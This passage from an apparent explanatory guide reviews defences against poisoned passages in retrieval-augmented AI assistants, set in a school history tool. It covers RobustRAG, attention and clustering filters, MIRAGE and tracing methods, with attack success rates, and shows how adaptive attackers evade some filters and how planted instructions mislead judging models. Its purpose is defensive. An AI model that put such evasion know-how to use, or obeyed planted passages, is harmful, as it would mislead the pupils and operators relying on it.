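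Certified accuracy is the share of questions that a system provably answers correctly whatever a limited number of planted passages contain. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG reached 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy. Ordinary RAG reached 69% without an attack and had no certified accuracy, so RobustRAG's protection did not reduce accuracy on clean questions in this set. Xu and colleagues give RobustRAG's certified accuracy as 69–71% on the multiple-choice version of these questions and 31–38% on the open version. The main tests assumed about one planted passage in ten. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate (ASR) from over 90% to about 10%.

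Accuracy on some clean questions should fall more than these averages suggest. If an answer needs facts from two passages, the model can't work it out from either one alone. Larger groups would help, but they leave fewer votes, and one planted passage spoils its whole group. Ten passages in pairs, for example, give five votes. The keyword version also needs one model call per group and another for the final answer.

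*GuardRAG*, which proposes a rival defence, reports weaker results for RobustRAG in tests with ten candidate passages per question. With Llama 2 13B and three planted passages, RobustRAG cut the ASR from 68–74% to 20–33%, depending on the dataset. With five planted passages, the ASR was still 62–76%, which is unsurprising because half the passages were false. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG made little consistent difference, whether three or five passages were planted.

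A school can use RobustRAG's voting rule as a check without installing RobustRAG. On a clean copy of the system, staff could have the model answer each factual syllabus question from one passage at a time and count the votes for each answer. Questions where the right answer leads by only one vote most need another good source.

### Removing passages that dominate the context

As a model writes each token, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of the text it has read. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) found that a planted passage receives far more attention than genuine passages, which receive nearly equal shares, wherever the planted passage appears in the context. Its Attention-Variance Filter repeatedly removes the passage with the largest share until the shares are nearly equal or it reaches a limit on removals.

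Suppose five passages receive 12%, 14%, 11%, 13% and 50% of the attention. The variance of these shares is 0.023. If the filter removed the fifth passage, the other four might receive 24%, 28%, 22% and 26%, with a variance of 0.0005, and the filter would stop removing passages. But the fifth passage could also be a parish record that rightly receives the most attention because it is the only one that answers the pupil's question. The filter also needs the model's attention weights, which a school usually can't get if it uses a commercial model over the internet.

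*GuardRAG*, the clustering filter mentioned earlier, looks for passages that support each other suspiciously closely. Among groups of at least three similar passages, it removes the one with the highest combined score for relevance, size and tightness. With five passages planted per question, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded against this filter on 0.8% of Natural Questions queries, 4.0% of HotpotQA queries and 8.0% of MS MARCO queries, averaged over six models, including GPT-5.

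When the attacker knew how the defence worked and chose less similar passages, the attack success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% without the defence. A cruder attack, which tried to split the five planted passages into groups of three and two, succeeded only 6% of the time. The filter can delete only one group, yet it still removed 99% of the planted passages, so the two groups were probably too similar for it to separate.

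Agreement among genuine passages also lowers accuracy. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% when the source contained several paraphrases of the correct passages, which is roughly the situation of a school with three textbooks for the same course. The filter can't stop single-passage attacks because it ignores groups of fewer than three.

### Comparing documents with the model's own knowledge

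*Astute RAG* (2024) describes a method that treats the model's memory as another source. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) explains, the model first writes passages from memory. It then labels each passage as remembered or retrieved, groups those that agree and discards what seems unreliable, and it may repeat this step. Finally, it writes one answer from each group and chooses between them, considering where the information came from, how many sources confirm it and how confident the model is.

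Eletter and colleagues designed their MIRAGE defence for long answers, in which small errors are easy to miss. (An unrelated attack has the same name.) It works in four steps:

1. Split the retrieved passages into sentences and treat each as a claim.
2. Use a small language model to judge whether claims from different passages support or contradict each other. Search for evidence against the most prominent claims.
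3. Remove claims until the remaining set is as consistent and well supported as possible.
4. If too many contradictions remain, or the claims come from too few websites, ignore the documents and have the model answer from its own knowledge. Otherwise, give it only the remaining claims.

In the third step, the software tries to find the set of claims *S* that maximises

$$F(S)=\sum_{c\in S}s(c)+\sum_{i,j\in S}\big(w^{\text{support}}_{ij}-w^{\text{contradict}}_{ij}\big)$$

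where the second sum covers linked pairs of claims and the weights *w* measure how strongly each pair agrees or conflicts. The score *s* of a claim depends mainly on how many other claims support it, with smaller contributions from the reputation of its website and its retrieval score.

The table compares these methods on the polluted passages described earlier, using the same factual score out of 100. Each figure is an average over four sets of questions.

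| Method | GPT-4o-mini, half polluted | GPT-4o-mini, all polluted | Qwen3-8B, half polluted | Qwen3-8B, all polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 | 58.2 | 38.3 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 71.4 |

Astute RAG did much better than ordinary RAG, but these models would have scored even higher without any documents. Of the three defences, only MIRAGE beat answering from memory. On clean passages, it scored slightly higher than ordinary RAG (87.6 against 85.3 with GPT-4o-mini).

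Much of MIRAGE's protection came from ignoring the documents. It used them for 87.2% of questions when the passages were clean, 48.6% when half were polluted, and none when all were polluted. The score of 78.0 with all passages polluted therefore measures what GPT-4o-mini learned in training. This score is slightly higher than the one without retrieval, perhaps because the fallback prompt instructs the model to express uncertainty and avoid speculation. When Eletter and colleagues removed the check on the number of websites, the score fell from 78.0 to 57.3.

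The test also favoured the defence. A model had rewritten each passage separately, so the errors would often contradict each other, and MIRAGE is designed to detect such contradictions. An attacker who repeats the same falsehood on several websites would avoid them, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that such text may appear trustworthy. They also note that the method can miss misinformation that misleads by omission.

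### Local facts and open disputes

All these defences need something to compare a claim with, and the history assistant often has nothing. If only one worksheet gives the number of evictions in a village, no other passages can be used to check it, and the model has no reliable memory of the number. Disputes among historians cause a different problem because genuine sources contradict each other. The table gives the likely result for each method, inferred from how the method works.

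| Method | A false worksheet is the only source on a village | Historians disagree about a war |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The false number wins because no other passage answers the question | The view with fewer passages may disappear |
| Attention-Variance Filter | It may remove the worksheet, but would do the same to a correct one | It may remove whichever passage answers the question most directly |
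| *GuardRAG* | It keeps the worksheet because one passage is not a group | It may remove several passages that share an interpretation |
| Astute RAG | The model probably accepts the number, or trusts a guess of its own | The answer probably leans towards the view most common in training data |
| MIRAGE | It ignores the worksheet because there are too few sources, and the model may guess | Contradictions may lead it to ignore all the documents |

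MIRAGE counts websites, which could also cause a problem in a school. A school's textbooks and worksheets may all come from one internal address, so software that counted them as one source could reject a good collection. An operator would need to count authors or publishers instead.

For questions like these, it seems better to show pupils how much support an answer has than to let software choose one answer. The model could still answer from each passage separately, as in RobustRAG. If the answers differ, the assistant could report each one with its source. If only one passage answers the question, the assistant could say that the number comes from a single worksheet. The pupil might still believe a false number, but would know that it had little support.

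### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once somebody reports a wrong answer, the operator can trace it to the passages that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which retrieves the passages for the reported question and has a language model identify those responsible for the wrong answer. It excludes them and retrieves again, repeating until the model flags no passages in the top-k.

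*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which scores each passage's responsibility for a wrong answer. The method first determines how far down the ranking to look. The system answers the question from the five highest-ranked passages, then from the next five, and so on, until only half of these sets have produced the wrong answer. The search ends after ten passages if the first set produces it and the second does not, or after 20 if the first two sets produce it and the next two do not.

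Each passage *u* then gets the score

$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

*ES* is the similarity between the passage and the question in the embedding space. *SC* measures how easily a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and *GC* how easily it can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question. The bars show that all three are on a common scale. The software then sorts the scores into two clusters and treats the passages in the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

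Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks with five planted passages per question. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin classified 98–100% of the passages it examined correctly. RAGForensics classified 97–98% correctly for the five attacks that caused false answers, but only 29–45% for the four that caused refusals. Zhang and colleagues think the instructions in those passages misled the model judging them. Deleting the passages RAGOrigin identified as poisoned cut the attack success rate to 1% or less on all five datasets.

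Both methods need the question and the wrong answer. RAGOrigin also assumes that poisoning caused the error. Because it always divides the scores into two clusters, it might flag a harmless passage when the error came from the model itself. A teacher should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong and that a retrieved passage contains the claim. Otherwise, a pupil who reported a correct answer as false could get a textbook passage removed.

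Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which can raise an alarm before the system answers. For each token in a retrieved passage, it calculates

$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\big\rVert_2$$

This measures how strongly a small change to the token's embedding *x*ᵢ would affect the model's probability of writing *y*, where *y* is a stock opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase turns up in several passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as *y*. It raises an alarm if influential words recur this time too, and these words often reveal the attacker's intended answer.

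With a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets of passages and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. But among 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question, and say they have not validated it against single-passage attacks.

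If ten of 1,000 questions retrieved poisoned passages, these rates would produce about nine correct alarms and 130 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen and running further checks on whatever it flags.

| Method | What it needs first | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The question, the wrong answer and access to the source | 97–98% on false answers, 29–45% on refusals | Planted instructions can mislead the judging model |
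| RAGOrigin | The same, plus a small model that gives token probabilities | 98–100% | It assumes that poisoning caused the error |
| TRACE | The question, the retrieved passages and the model's internal calculations | Detects 88%, with 13% false alarms | Genuine agreement looks suspicious, and single passages may escape |

Tracing is harder for slanted answers. In the Maji Maji example, it would probably point to the passages about missionaries and African soldiers, which were accurate. The fault lay in the headings that pushed out the passages on forced labour and famine. The operator needs to read the passages ranked just below the cut-off and correct the ranking instead of deleting anything.

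Staff at a school without these tools can do a simple version by hand, giving the model the pupil's question with one logged passage at a time and seeing which passages produce the false claim. Removing one passage at a time is less reliable because, if two passages contain the false claim, the answer may stay wrong whichever one is removed.

### Repairing the source

Tran and colleagues note that tracing methods are still mainly used for diagnosis, so the operator has to do the repair. The procedure below follows from how these systems copy and store text.

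1. **Stop serving the passage.** Exclude it from search immediately, but keep a copy with its provenance record as evidence. If it came from a web page, block the address too, or the next weekly load may bring it back. If it contained an instruction, turn off the assistant's tools and memory until someone has checked them.

2. **Find copies and related passages.** The same sentence may be in the neighbouring passage because of overlap, and in other versions of the file. Search for the claim in different words, and check other files from the same uploader or website. Look below the top-k as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that some planted passages may rank just below the cut-off and could cause the same error later. Knowledge graphs, saved notes and worksheets made from the assistant's answers may also contain the claim.

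3. **Re-index.** First close the route by which the text got in, for example by changing a stolen password. Then delete the passages, rebuild any affected part of the graph and clear stored answers. Add a correct source if possible, because a gap leaves the model to rely on its memory or on the next bad passage.

4. **Retest.** Ask the original question several times, reword it, and ask about related people and places. Rerun some ordinary questions as well, and compare everything with the results from before the incident. If the false claim returns, go back to the second step.

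5. **Check the logs for affected pupils.** Find every answer for which the model read one of the bad passages, then check which answers repeated the claim. For this, the log has to contain the text of each passage as it was that day, since a file may have changed since.

6. **Correct what pupils were taught.** Tell them what was wrong, what the evidence shows and how the school knows. Check essays, revision notes and any lesson in which a teacher used the answer.

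The fifth step matters because pupils seldom report errors. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, the false story appeared in 96 answers. A school that waited for complaints would hear about only a few, but a search of the logs could find them all. The logs contain children's questions, some of them private, so the school should limit who can read them and decide in advance how long to keep them. A term is a reasonable minimum, because a teacher may not notice the error until marking essays. If the logs are incomplete, the school can give the correction to the whole class.

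Pupils should not lose marks for repeating what the school's own assistant told them. If the text insulted a community, the school should acknowledge the insult and apologise, as well as correcting the facts, and ask people from that community how to explain it to the class. It should avoid repeating the insult to pupils who never saw it.

### Warnings and visible sources

A warning can reach a pupil before the school has found the error. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) tested warnings with 18 people who answered 18 multiple-choice questions based on a US history textbook. Each question came with an AI-written answer that was correct, contained subtle errors or biased wording, or was clearly wrong. One group saw no warning, another the usual notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, and the third a warning about the specific problem in each answer.

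| Warning | Correct AI answer | Subtle error or bias | Clear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

The figures show how often participants answered correctly, and are consistent with six people per group answering six questions of each kind. If so, participants given the tailored warning answered 29 questions on clear errors correctly, against 25 for those given the standard notice. That difference is too small to settle which is better. The evidence that some warning helps is stronger (overall *p* = 0.006), but in groups this small, one or two unusually careful people could still have a large effect.

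People who saw tailored warnings trusted the system more than the others, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Some participants were confused or annoyed, and one asked why the system couldn't just give the right answer if it could warn them. This is a fair objection. The researchers could tailor the warnings because they had prepared the errors themselves. A school usually doesn't know that an answer based on a planted passage is false, and if it did, it would correct the answer.

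The school knows where each passage came from, so it can base warnings on that. The assistant might say that a number comes from a worksheet no teacher has reviewed, and that no other source in the collection confirms it. This warning would be useful whether the number was planted, mistaken or correct. Warnings should appear only when there is a specific reason, since pupils will probably learn to ignore a notice that comes with every answer.

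Showing the source also gives pupils a way to check an answer, but many won't use it. Learners who used the faulty statistics chatbot rarely reported its errors, even though they could look things up. Checking needs to take very little effort, so the assistant should display the exact passage the model read next to the claim it supports, with its author, date and review status. Displaying the extracted text also reveals hidden sentences that a link to the original file would not reveal. But a source that repeats a false claim can make it more convincing, so for topics with few sources, a teacher could have pupils find a second, independent source before using the claim in their work.
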